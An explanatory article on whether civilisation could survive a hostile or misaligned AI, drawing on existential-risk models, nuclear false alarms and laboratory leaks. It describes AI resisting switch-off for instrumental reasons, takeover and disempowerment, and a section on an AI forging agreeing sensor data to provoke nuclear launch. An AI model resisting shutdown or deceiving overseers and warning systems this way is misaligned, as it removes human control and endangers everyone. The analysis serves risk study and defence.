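# Could human civilisation survive a hostile or misaligned AI?

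## What would it mean for civilisation to survive a hostile AI?

A hostile AI is an AI system that acts against human survival or human control, whatever the cause. Its makers may have built it to do harm, or its goals may differ from the ones they intended, in which case researchers call it misaligned. Whether civilisation could survive such a system is a question in the study of existential risk, which also covers asteroid impacts, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the possible causes, gives the field's usual definition, under which a risk is existential if it could bring an early end to intelligent life from Earth, or permanently destroy most of what that life could have achieved.

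That definition covers several different outcomes, and arguments about AI often shift between them. The argument that a few people would surely survive in remote places answers a claim about extinction, but it leaves open whether the survivors would have hospitals or a government, and who or what would be in charge.

### Three outcomes

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three endings and ask for separate evidence for each.

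Extinction is the death of every human being, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. People live in a very wide range of environments, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce, and outpace people's ability to learn about the threat and respond.

Civilisational collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of large-scale government, industry and trade across most of the world, in which some people survive. Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as existential only if it is irreversible, meaning that the survivors have permanently lost the capacity to rebuild. A collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable, so evidence that a society has not recovered by a particular date does not establish that it never will.

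Permanent disempowerment would leave people alive, and perhaps healthy and prosperous, but unable to steer their own future or realistically regain that ability. It could happen suddenly, through a takeover in which one AI, or many acting together, gain control that people cannot reverse. It could also happen slowly, through many separate decisions to hand authority to machines, though handing over a task is not disempowerment as long as people can still take it back.

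Avoiding one of these outcomes does not guarantee avoiding the others. If a war or a disease killed most of humanity and left scattered farming communities with no working state, factory or long-distance trade, humanity would have escaped extinction but civilisation would have collapsed. People could also be disempowered without a collapse, if the power stations ran and the shops were full but AI systems allocated the world's resources and nobody could overrule or replace them. Or people could defeat the AI and keep every decision in human hands, but only by shutting down the networks that carried payments, fuel orders and food deliveries. If the economies that relied on those networks did not restart for generations, civilisation would have collapsed even though people had kept control. Extinction could in principle happen to a functioning society, without a collapse coming first.

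Surviving in the full sense therefore means avoiding all three outcomes. If, for illustration, the chance of avoiding each were 90 per cent, the chance of avoiding all three would be about 73 per cent if the outcomes were independent, which Sienicki and Sienicki decline to assume. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how far the outcomes overlap.

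### The kind of AI in question

An AI needs more than intelligence to be dangerous on this scale. A system may be brilliant at mathematics but have no influence outside its conversations with users. Sienicki and Sienicki describe five properties that could turn ability into large effects. Capability is skill at the relevant tasks. Autonomy is the freedom to choose and carry out steps without human approval at each one. Access means having channels to the outside world, such as software tools, accounts, or people who act on the system's output. Persistence lets the system's activity continue and build over time. Strategic competence is the ability to anticipate how others will react and to change plans when a first attempt fails.

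The hostile AI that matters most for survival has all five to a high degree and faces safeguards too weak to stop it at the start. Lesser systems can also do great damage. A malicious person could cause a catastrophe with an AI that has almost no autonomy, and a single action can have lasting effects even if it isn't part of a long campaign.

None of the five properties involves consciousness or emotion. The usual argument for why an AI might act against people rests on instrumental value, the value something has as a means to something else, and does not require hatred. Suppose an AI's only goal is to complete a long research project, which has a 0.9 probability of success if the AI keeps running and 0.3 if someone switches it off (the numbers are invented). If the AI ranks actions solely by the project's chance of success, it will rank staying on above accepting the switch-off, even though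 survival is not part of its goal. Money, computing power and freedom from inspection can gain value in the same way. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an extreme outcome in which a highly capable system treats human oversight as an obstacle, gets round it, and then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes, causing human extinction as a side effect.

The argument does not show that a system will carry out an action it ranks highly. A real system may have no stable goal of this kind, or no means of acting on one. Its designers may also give weight to authorised interruption, which can reverse the ranking. Turner and colleagues gave the argument some mathematical support in 2021 by showing that the best possible strategies in certain formal models tend to keep options open. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that trained systems need not follow the best possible strategy, so only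 evidence about actual systems can settle how they behave. The argument does establish that an absence of malice is no protection. How likely a hostile AI is remains a separate question, and researchers' estimates differ widely.

### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and resilience

How much harm a hostile AI could do depends partly on the AI and partly on the world it acts in. Disaster researchers have standard terms for separating the two. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause harm. Exposure is the situation of people and property in the places the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is what makes those people and places more susceptible to damage.

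The AI Safety Book's *Risk Decomposition* uses icy roads to illustrate hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The ice is the hazard, and a council can reduce it by spreading grit. Exposure is how much people drive on the ice, and they can reduce it by making only essential trips. Vulnerability is how badly a crash would hurt them, and a seatbelt reduces it. Drivers who can't change the weather can still lower their risk by reducing their exposure and vulnerability.

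Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply the same division to threats to humanity as a whole, and write existential risk as hazard times vulnerability times exposure. They argue that researchers have studied hazards at the expense of the other two factors. On AI, they argue, researchers have mostly focused on whether a superintelligent system would share human values, and much less on the weaknesses in human societies that could turn an ordinary shock into an existential catastrophe. Some of those weaknesses result from inaction or careless action. Others are deliberate, as when an intelligence agency finds a flaw in critical infrastructure software and leaves it open for its own use.

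For a hostile AI, exposure would be the machines, institutions and people it could reach, and vulnerability would be whatever makes them fail badly once it reaches them, such as dependence on a single supplier. Liu and colleagues accept that exposure and vulnerability hardly matter for a few overwhelming hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes this region of space uninhabitable. Much of the disagreement about surviving a hostile AI is about whether a sufficiently capable system belongs in that group. If it does, only prevention would help; otherwise, stronger power grids and larger food stores could determine whether civilisation survives.

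Resilience is the ability to absorb a shock, keep essential functions going and recover. In the icy road example, it includes the ambulance, the hospital, and the neighbour who can do the school run while the driver's leg heals. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions, major cyberattacks, pandemics and several other catastrophes, found no place on Earth resilient to all of them. Australia did best across the widest range, but it would need continued trade and international cooperation. The study did not cover hostile AI.

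### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives a useful, simple model of how these defences combine, with three layers between humanity and extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps a catastrophe from becoming global once it has started. Resilience, used here in a narrower sense than above, keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction.

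For AI, prevention would include testing a system before release and limiting what it can access. Response would include detecting a system that had escaped control and cutting it off from computers and money. Resilience would depend on things like isolated communities and stored food.

A threat must get past all three layers to cause extinction. If *c* is the chance that prevention fails, *g* the chance that response then fails, and *e* the chance that resilience then fails, the probability of extinction is

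*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Suppose each layer has a one in ten chance of failing. Then *p* is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, so three mediocre defences together make a good one. Now suppose that the threat is an opponent, and that any opponent able to beat the first layer has a 0.6 chance of beating each later layer.

| | Accident | Capable opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Response then fails | 0.1 | 0.6 |
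| Resilience then fails | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| All three fail | 0.001 | 0.036 |

The risk is 36 times higher, even though prevention is as good as before. Nobody has measured these numbers. They only illustrate how much the risk depends on the later layers.

The formula holds in both columns because *g* and *e* are each the chance of failure given that the previous layer has failed. It would be a mistake to estimate them from ordinary accidents and then apply them to a world in which something has just defeated the best safeguards available. Even if only a small share of prevention failures involve a capable opponent, those cases can account for most of the overall probability. If nine in ten failures of prevention behaved like accidents and one in ten involved such an opponent, the overall probability would be 0.0045, and the cases involving an opponent would account for four-fifths of it.

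A reasonable objection to the figure of 0.6 is that the skills that defeat one layer may be useless against the next. An AI that fooled its testers would have shown that it was good at deception, but that is of limited help in reaching a fishing village with no internet connection. How closely success at one layer predicts success at the next is an empirical question. The answer probably differs between response, which relies heavily on computers and communications, and resilience, which relies on them less.

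Layers can also fail together even without an opponent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against storing the plan for a power cut on computers that need power, and they acknowledge that their analysis omits interactions between the layers. Their main practical conclusion is that halving any one of the three probabilities halves the total, so a large enough budget should usually be split across all three layers.

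The model is about extinction, but it can easily be adapted to collapse by making the last factor the chance that a global catastrophe brings civilisation down. It fits disempowerment poorly, because people could lose control gradually, without a catastrophe to prompt a response.

### Accidents and opponents

The two columns of the table differ because an intelligent opponent may adapt to the defences in its way, while an accident does not. Suppose the owner of a building with ten doors fits new locks to nine of them. This removes nine-tenths of the danger if trouble strikes a door at random, but a burglar who tries each door in turn will still find the one without a new lock.

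Terrorism analysts faced this problem long before it arose for AI. Their standard method, probabilistic risk assessment, was developed for engineered systems and assigns each possible failure a probability. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the method does not adequately capture how terrorists research their options before choosing one. According to Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, a bioterrorism study by Parnell, Smith and Moxley of the United States Military Academy found that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can rank risks in the wrong order and may underestimate them. They proposed instead modelling a sequence of moves in which the defender acts, the attacker chooses based on that action, and the defender responds. They would still use the older method to assess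 what an adversary can do, how vulnerable the targets are and how bad the results would be.

These studies concern human attackers, and they apply to AI only to the extent that the AI has strategic competence. A strategically competent AI would also affect the last layer of defence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "agency risk" for threats in which a deliberate actor, human or machine, tries to reach everyone, and they point out that such an actor could anticipate people's plans for survival. Unlike a virus, it could look for shelters. Human defenders can adapt too, but a long record of surviving accidents and natural disasters is weaker evidence about surviving an opponent than it first appears.

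By 2026 the question had become urgent because AI systems were already planning, using tools and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. They were also helping with research to build more capable systems, while the methods for controlling AI were still imperfect.

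## How close has the world come to nuclear war by mistake, and why did it not happen?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but there have been many near misses, events that could have led to catastrophe but did not. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) reviewed them in *Too Close for Comfort* for Chatham House, a policy institute in London. They counted at least 13 since 1962, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 ‘disturbing’ nuclear near-misses*.

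In these cases people had minutes to judge whether an attack had begun, often from evidence that machines had processed, so they give some idea of how well human safeguards hold up under pressure. But every case described here began with an error or a misunderstanding, and nobody was trying to start a war by deception.

### A submarine in the Cuban missile crisis

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. By 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting them. One submarine, B-59, had exhausted its batteries and had to surface that night to recharge.

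The National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents, has pieced together what happened next. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower and met searchlights, cannon fire and aircraft 20 to 30 metres overhead. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had started. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, and the Americans did not know how close the submarine had come to firing it.

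This story is famous, but the evidence for it is limited. Ketov was not on B-59. Arkhipov was aboard, but in his only known public statement, in 1997, he left out his own role and avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo. He said that the captain could have dived by instinct, and that once the submarine was underwater nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or past it. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept unit on B-59, described a different sequence of events in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. He said Savitsky had his outburst before the submarine surfaced, then decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and a political officer. In both versions, an exhausted captain came close to using a nuclear weapon and a colleague helped to change his mind.

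### False alarms at NORAD

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) is the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979, its screens showed a large Soviet attack that did not exist. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Many accounts say instead that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which the same source calls a distortion.

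The false attack also appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although the president was not on it.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo included in Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers had noticed that NORAD's display conflicted with the warning sensors. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed nothing, and the warning satellites showed no launches. Senior officers held an emergency conference and judged the alarm false less than six minutes after it began. Brown concluded that the system corrected errors before they could spread dangerously.

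That reassuring account may be incomplete. In the headline to a release of further documents, the National Security Archive wrote that NORAD had concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". In a memoir, the former CIA director Robert Gates described a 3 a.m. call in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told of 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when he learned in a further call that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, so it is unclear during which false alarm Brzezinski was called.

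On that June night a different fault caused the alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, as a way to check that the lines were working. A chip costing less than 50 cents began putting 2s in place of some of the zeros. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed the next half hour from declassified records:

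| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon calls a conference to assess the display |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon raises it to a more serious level of conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
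| 02:58 | Strategic Air Command ends the alert |

According to a Senate report, every command post was convinced by 02:49 that the data were wrong. Podvig sees no reasonable explanation for raising the level of the conference at that point. Three days later, NORAD was running the same computers to try to reproduce the fault when the false missile warnings reappeared, and Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to their aircraft.

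### The autumn of 1983

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Relations with the United States were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. A siren sounded, and a satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more.

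A 2022 set of Chatham House case studies estimates that there were 8 to 15 minutes for checks. Petrov looked at the other satellite readings, which matched the first warning. The system rated the warning as highly reliable, which made him suspicious because he did not think it could reach that rating under the conditions. He had no confirmation from ground radar, and he did not believe the United States would start a war with so few missiles. He reported a false alarm. In an interview in *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (Los Angeles Times, 2015), he said he had been far from certain.

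The likely cause was sunlight reflected off clouds. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were aligned when the alarm sounded. Near the equinox, high clouds over the base could have reflected enough sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors to look like a missile's exhaust. The year after the alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that a reflection could not set off both at once.

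The Soviet system had several more checks above Petrov, who is often said to have saved the world. Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, "Nobody would've pressed the button." Alerts went up the chain of command automatically, and in Podvig's account the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, believes they would at least have waited for radar confirmation. If either is right, Petrov's decision eased the pressure on frightened leaders, but a different decision would probably not have caused a war by itself.

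Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its commanders practised moving to nuclear war. Historians disagree about how dangerous it was. Jones and Hoffman's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* cites American intelligence records showing that Soviet aircraft in East Germany stood on round-the-clock alert during the exercise, loaded with nuclear bombs. The records also describe preparations for using the bombs immediately. But the historian Simon Miles argued in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020) that Soviet leaders did not expect the exercise to turn into an attack.

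In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA, Fischer (1997) took the Soviet fears seriously but thought Western talk of a march towards war in 1983 was exaggerated, because the superpowers were not confronting each other directly anywhere. The alert is compatible with his view, since a military can load its bombs as a precaution while its leaders think an attack unlikely. The alert would still have made a false warning that week more dangerous, because the aircraft were closer to taking off.

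### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia a month earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* described what followed (in Roberts, 1998, *NATO Expansion*). To the radar operators the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine. Officers may also have feared that a single warhead exploding at high altitude would disable Russia's command system ahead of a larger attack. They had reason to fear a reprimand for a false alarm, but they feared missing a real attack more, so they passed the warning up. The warning activated the briefcases that would let President Yeltsin and two others authorise a launch. A Russian president would have had about eight minutes to fire before enemy missiles landed. Within that time, officers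 determined that the rocket was heading out to sea (Blair, 1997).

It is uncertain how far up the alarm went. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, and the former CIA official Peter Pry called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects the opposing accounts. Podvig told its editors that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin and that officials may have staged the briefcase scene a day later. He rated the danger at 3 out of 10. He had been less sceptical fifteen years earlier, when he wrote in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up. Another expert, Nikolai Sokov, reported that the alert did not reach the launch crews.

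### Luck or sound safeguards?

Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report on near misses, has argued that people underestimate the role of luck in nuclear history. It is a mistake to credit good management when a crisis ended well because of something nobody controlled. Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, replied to this kind of argument in a 2017 article, "On the Brink – Really?". He argued that most of the famous close calls were less close than people claim, and that cautious leaders and working safeguards explain the good outcomes better than luck does.

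The cases give both views some support. B-59 fits Pelopidas's view best, because no safety procedure had put a signalling officer on the stairs, and the brigade's chief of staff could travel on only one of the four submarines. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit Tertrais's view better, because officers quickly checked the false display against separate sensors. If Podvig describes it correctly, the Soviet practice of waiting for explosions would have been a safeguard even if Petrov had got it wrong.

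But calm conditions helped the safeguards work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that low tension in 1979 made people sceptical of the warning from the start. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, argued that the same alarm could have gone much worse during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles. If one serious false alarm occurs at a random time each year, and an acute crisis lasts two weeks, the chance that the alarm falls within the crisis is about 4 per cent. A few decades of alarms in mostly calm weeks therefore provide little evidence about how officers would handle one during a crisis.

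### Estimates of the yearly risk

The simplest way to estimate the risk of nuclear war is to count the years without one. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 92 per cent. Eighty years without nuclear war are therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one, which is weak evidence for the lower risk.

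The 81 years from 1945 to 2026 can rule out only quite high risks. The largest constant yearly risk *p* that is compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)^81 = 0.05

which gives a *p* of about 3.6 per cent. Even this assumes the same risk every year, when in reality much of it was probably concentrated in a few crises. If three years had each carried a 20 per cent risk and the rest none, the world would still have come through about half the time.

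Near misses offer more data than wars because there have been more of them. In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelsey Hostetler modelled accidental war between the United States and Russia as a chain of events in which a false alarm occurs, every stage of checking fails to catch it, and a leader decides to launch in response. They estimated how often each step would happen and multiplied the estimates, which gave a very wide range for the frequency of such a war.

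The range has to be wide because nobody can measure the chance that an alarm leads to a launch, as no leader has ever launched in response to one. Podvig's figures show how much the estimate depends on that chance. In 1979 and 1980 NORAD evaluated fewer than 100 events a year as potentially threatening to North America. If there were 100 a year and one in 10,000 led to a launch, the yearly risk would be about 1 per cent. If one in 100,000 did, it would be 0.1 per cent.

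In 2018, Baum, Robert de Neufville and Barrett widened the approach to cover 14 ways a nuclear war could start, including deliberate attack and escalation from a conventional war, and compiled 60 historical incidents. They presented this as a first step towards an estimate and did not calculate a total probability. Bennett argues for studying individual incidents closely instead, since this can reveal how a failure develops even when there are too few cases for statistics. That seems the better use of the record, because the incidents are more reliable for identifying weak points, such as a test message that looks like an attack, than for supporting any particular yearly probability.

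### What survivors cannot observe

Learning from a history that ended well may have a deeper problem. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, and they called the resulting gap in the record an "anthropic shadow". Suppose a disaster strikes 500 of 1,000 worlds and kills everyone in 450 of them. People remain in the 500 worlds it missed and in 50 of those it struck. Only 50 of these 550 populations, or 9 per cent, will find the disaster in their past, although it struck 50 per cent of all the worlds.

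The effect depends heavily on how deadly the disaster is. If it left survivors in nine cases out of ten, 47 per cent of the remaining populations would have the disaster in their past, which is close to the true rate. Even a very large nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the effect on nuclear history should be fairly small.

Critics also dispute the reasoning itself. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but could still sensibly suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Critics argue that humanity's survival is likewise some evidence that the risk was low. Suppose that 500 worlds are safe and another 500 each have an even chance of losing everyone. On average, all 500 safe worlds and about 250 dangerous ones would survive, so a survivor who could be in any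 of them should think a safe world twice as likely. Defenders of the shadow reply that a survivor in either kind of world was bound to observe survival, so observing it favours neither. Philosophers have not settled whether one's own existence counts as evidence.

### What a hostile AI would change

The people who caught these errors had something to check the warnings against. In 1979 they had satellites and radars. In 1983 ground radar detected nothing, and the warning showed oddly few missiles. A hostile AI with enough access could remove those clues by making separate sources agree and showing an attack of a believable size. It could also wait for a crisis in which leaders already expected an attack. The figures for accidental war do not cover this, because they are calculated as if alarms were random.

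A common safeguard proposed against mistaken launches is to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that they should be. Podvig's study of June 1980 suggests that such a rule guarantees little by itself. Officers gave great weight to a display of random numbers even though their own sensors showed no attack. Podvig asks what would have happened if the display had been an assessment by a sophisticated AI. Calling NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the AI had produced the assessment.

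Chatham House draws a more hopeful lesson from Petrov, who had an engineering background and had spent weeks debugging the main computer. It recommends that duty officers learn the limits of their systems and feel free to question them. This would help against an AI that made mistakes, but less against one that predicted what an experienced officer would check and prepared evidence to pass those checks.

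Forging a convincing attack would still be difficult. The AI would have to corrupt several sensor networks, and probably the telephone lines between command centres, without anyone noticing a mismatch. Differences between systems make this harder. After the second alarm in June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, so the two would not necessarily have shared a flaw. Countries that replace varied systems with a single AI system, or with several built on the same model, would lose some of that protection.

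Launch policy probably matters even more. A false display alone can trick a country into war only if that country plans to fire before enemy missiles land, rather than wait for nuclear explosions, and it would then have just minutes to discover the deception. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought that American safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when firing under attack became part of war planning. Automation can also reduce the number of people an AI would need to deceive. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system allowed a few officers in a bunker to send launch orders if they had lost contact with their leaders and nuclear bombs were going off.

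A hostile AI might not need to fake a missile attack. The danger on B-59 came from a captain who misunderstood real lights and gunfire, and an AI that could interfere with communications between two frightened governments might cause a similar misunderstanding on a larger scale. Suspicion of warning data could also be dangerous. The senators who investigated the 1980 alarms worried that an enemy might feed false data into the warning system to confuse its operators. Podvig notes that operators trained to expect this would judge everything they saw differently. They might catch a forged attack, but they might also disbelieve a genuine report that no attack was under way.

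## What do laboratory accidents, bioweapons programmes and pandemics show?

Officers cancelled the nuclear false alarms before anyone died, but in a biological accident the pathogen has usually infected someone before anyone notices. The outcome then depends on how far it spreads. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counted 70 reported escapes from laboratories between 1901 and 2024. Four in five caused illness in the wider community, and about two in five killed someone. Escapes that harm nobody are seldom recorded, so a typical escape is probably less dangerous than these figures suggest.

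### The 1977 influenza

In May 1977 an influenza virus appeared in north-east China and then spread around the world. It mostly affected people aged 26 or under, because older people had been exposed to almost the same virus in the 1950s. Influenza viruses normally change a great deal over two decades, but this one had barely changed since about 1950, so someone had almost certainly kept it in a freezer.

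How the 1977 virus got out is still disputed. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared three explanations. They thought a biological weapon unlikely, since experts do not believe the Soviet programme seriously pursued influenza as a weapon. A single laboratory accident would not easily explain why nearly identical viruses appeared in three parts of China at almost the same time. They favoured a vaccine trial that went wrong, either because the vaccine contained live virus that had not been weakened enough, or because researchers deliberately infected volunteers to test a vaccine. An influenza outbreak at an American army base in 1976 had just revived interest in vaccines against this type of virus.

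Genetic evidence published in 2026 supports a laboratory origin for the 1977 virus. Joel Wertheim and colleagues compared the mutations that viruses had gained before several outbreaks. UC San Diego's *Recent Pandemic Viruses Jumped to Humans Without Prior Adaptation* reports that only the 1977 virus had the pattern typical of viruses grown in laboratories. James Lloyd-Smith, a disease ecologist, warned in The New York Times (2026) that scientists' samples capture only a fraction of a virus's evolution. The pattern would also be much the same whether the virus spread from a vaccine trial or leaked from the laboratory preparing the vaccine.

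Nobody contained the 1977 flu outbreak. The Soviet Union reported it to the World Health Organization (WHO) about four months after it began, and China reported it after a year. At the US Air Force Academy, 76 per cent of the cadets fell ill within nine days. ThePrint's *Lab leak is the biggest suspect in 1977 flu pandemic* gives a death toll of more than 700,000, which would be about 17 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide. Rozo and Gronvall cite a death rate of about 5 per 100,000, slightly lower than for ordinary seasonal influenza. Their rate comes from American records, so it does not rule out the higher worldwide toll, but most accounts agree that the virus was mild.

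### Birmingham and Sverdlovsk

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. She fell ill on 11 August 1978, ten months after the world's last natural case of smallpox, in Somalia. A doctor thought her rash was a reaction to medicine, but doctors diagnosed smallpox 13 days after her first symptoms (Shooter, 1980, *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*).

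Parker died on 11 September. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered, and nobody else is known to have caught it. Health officials traced and isolated her contacts, and had vaccinated more than 500 people by 28 August, according to the BBC's *How smallpox claimed its final victim*. A vaccine was ready, and smallpox usually takes 10 to 12 days to produce symptoms, which gave officials time to find people. Investigators never established how the virus reached Parker, and a court dismissed the case against the university. There had been two earlier warnings, a laboratory infection in London in 1973 that led to two deaths and a 1966 outbreak of 73 cases in which the first patient was probably another photographer in Parker's department.

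The next year, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped where the victims had been and compared the map with wind records. The comparison pointed to a release on 2 April. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died. Most of the 77 had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, downwind of the laboratory. Doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April, gave antibiotics to patients' households and offered vaccination to 59,000 people. Anthrax does not normally pass between people, so the doctors did not have to break a chain of infection.

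The army did not tell local health officials what had happened, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that the officials might have saved more lives if they had known. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized the hospital records. When Soviet physicians presented the meat explanation in the United States in 1988, Meselson and several future co-authors found it plausible. President Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk* notes that the Soviet Union continued its weapons programme throughout those 13 years, although the treaty banning such weapons had been in force since 1975.

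Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the civilian part of that programme, told Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter, and that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That death toll seems too high. At a ceramics factory in the path of the spores, 1 to 2 per cent of the workers fell ill. The same rate among the city's 1.2 million people would have meant 12,000 to 24,000 cases, which would still have been a catastrophe.

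### SARS in the laboratory

The first epidemic of SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a coronavirus, killed 774 people before the WHO declared it over in July 2003. Laboratories then became the main source of new infections. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* lists 17 confirmed cases after the declaration, 13 of them linked to laboratories.

A student in Singapore caught SARS from contaminated samples in August 2003 while working on a different virus. In December a scientist in Taiwan caught it after hurriedly cleaning up a spill, then flew to a conference. Neither infected anyone else. Dhawan and colleagues report that officials in Singapore identified 84 contacts of the student and quarantined 25.

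The 2004 SARS outbreak in Beijing spread further. A student at the National Institute of Virology fell ill in late March and travelled home by train. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Chinese officials told the WHO about a suspected case on 22 April, about four weeks after the student fell ill. They quarantined at least 747 people, and the outbreak stopped at nine cases. *Breaches of safety regulations are probable cause of recent SARS outbreak* (Parry, 2004) reported that the WHO blamed at least two lapses in safety procedures. Investigators later learned that two other students at the institute had caught SARS in February.

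These outbreaks stayed small partly because of the pathogens involved. Smallpox and SARS are deadly and contagious, but people who catch them usually become visibly ill, so officials could find patients and trace their contacts. The 1977 influenza spread too fast for that, but fortunately it was mild.

### Why deliberate programmes fell short

Aum Shinrikyo was a very wealthy Japanese cult with several scientifically trained members. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that it hoped to wipe out everyone except its own followers. It is best known for its 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people. Its earlier biological attacks are not known to have harmed anyone. In 1993 it released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one used to vaccinate animals. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the authorities learned the cause only after arresting cult members two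 years later.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed some of those members in prison. They found that the cult had put loyal insiders in charge of work they were not fully trained for, and that fear of discovery kept interrupting the work. Its members had read the scientific literature but lacked the practical skill that people usually learn by working beside someone who has it.

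The Soviet programme had far more people and money. Rozo and Gronvall write that it employed tens of thousands of scientists, and that one factory, which made influenza vaccine above ground, could produce 100 tons of each of its weapons a year. Even so, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that the results were poor for such a large effort. Secrecy kept scientists from learning what colleagues in other institutes knew. When the Soviet Union moved production of one weapon to a new plant, the plant took years to make it successfully, despite having written instructions and experienced staff.

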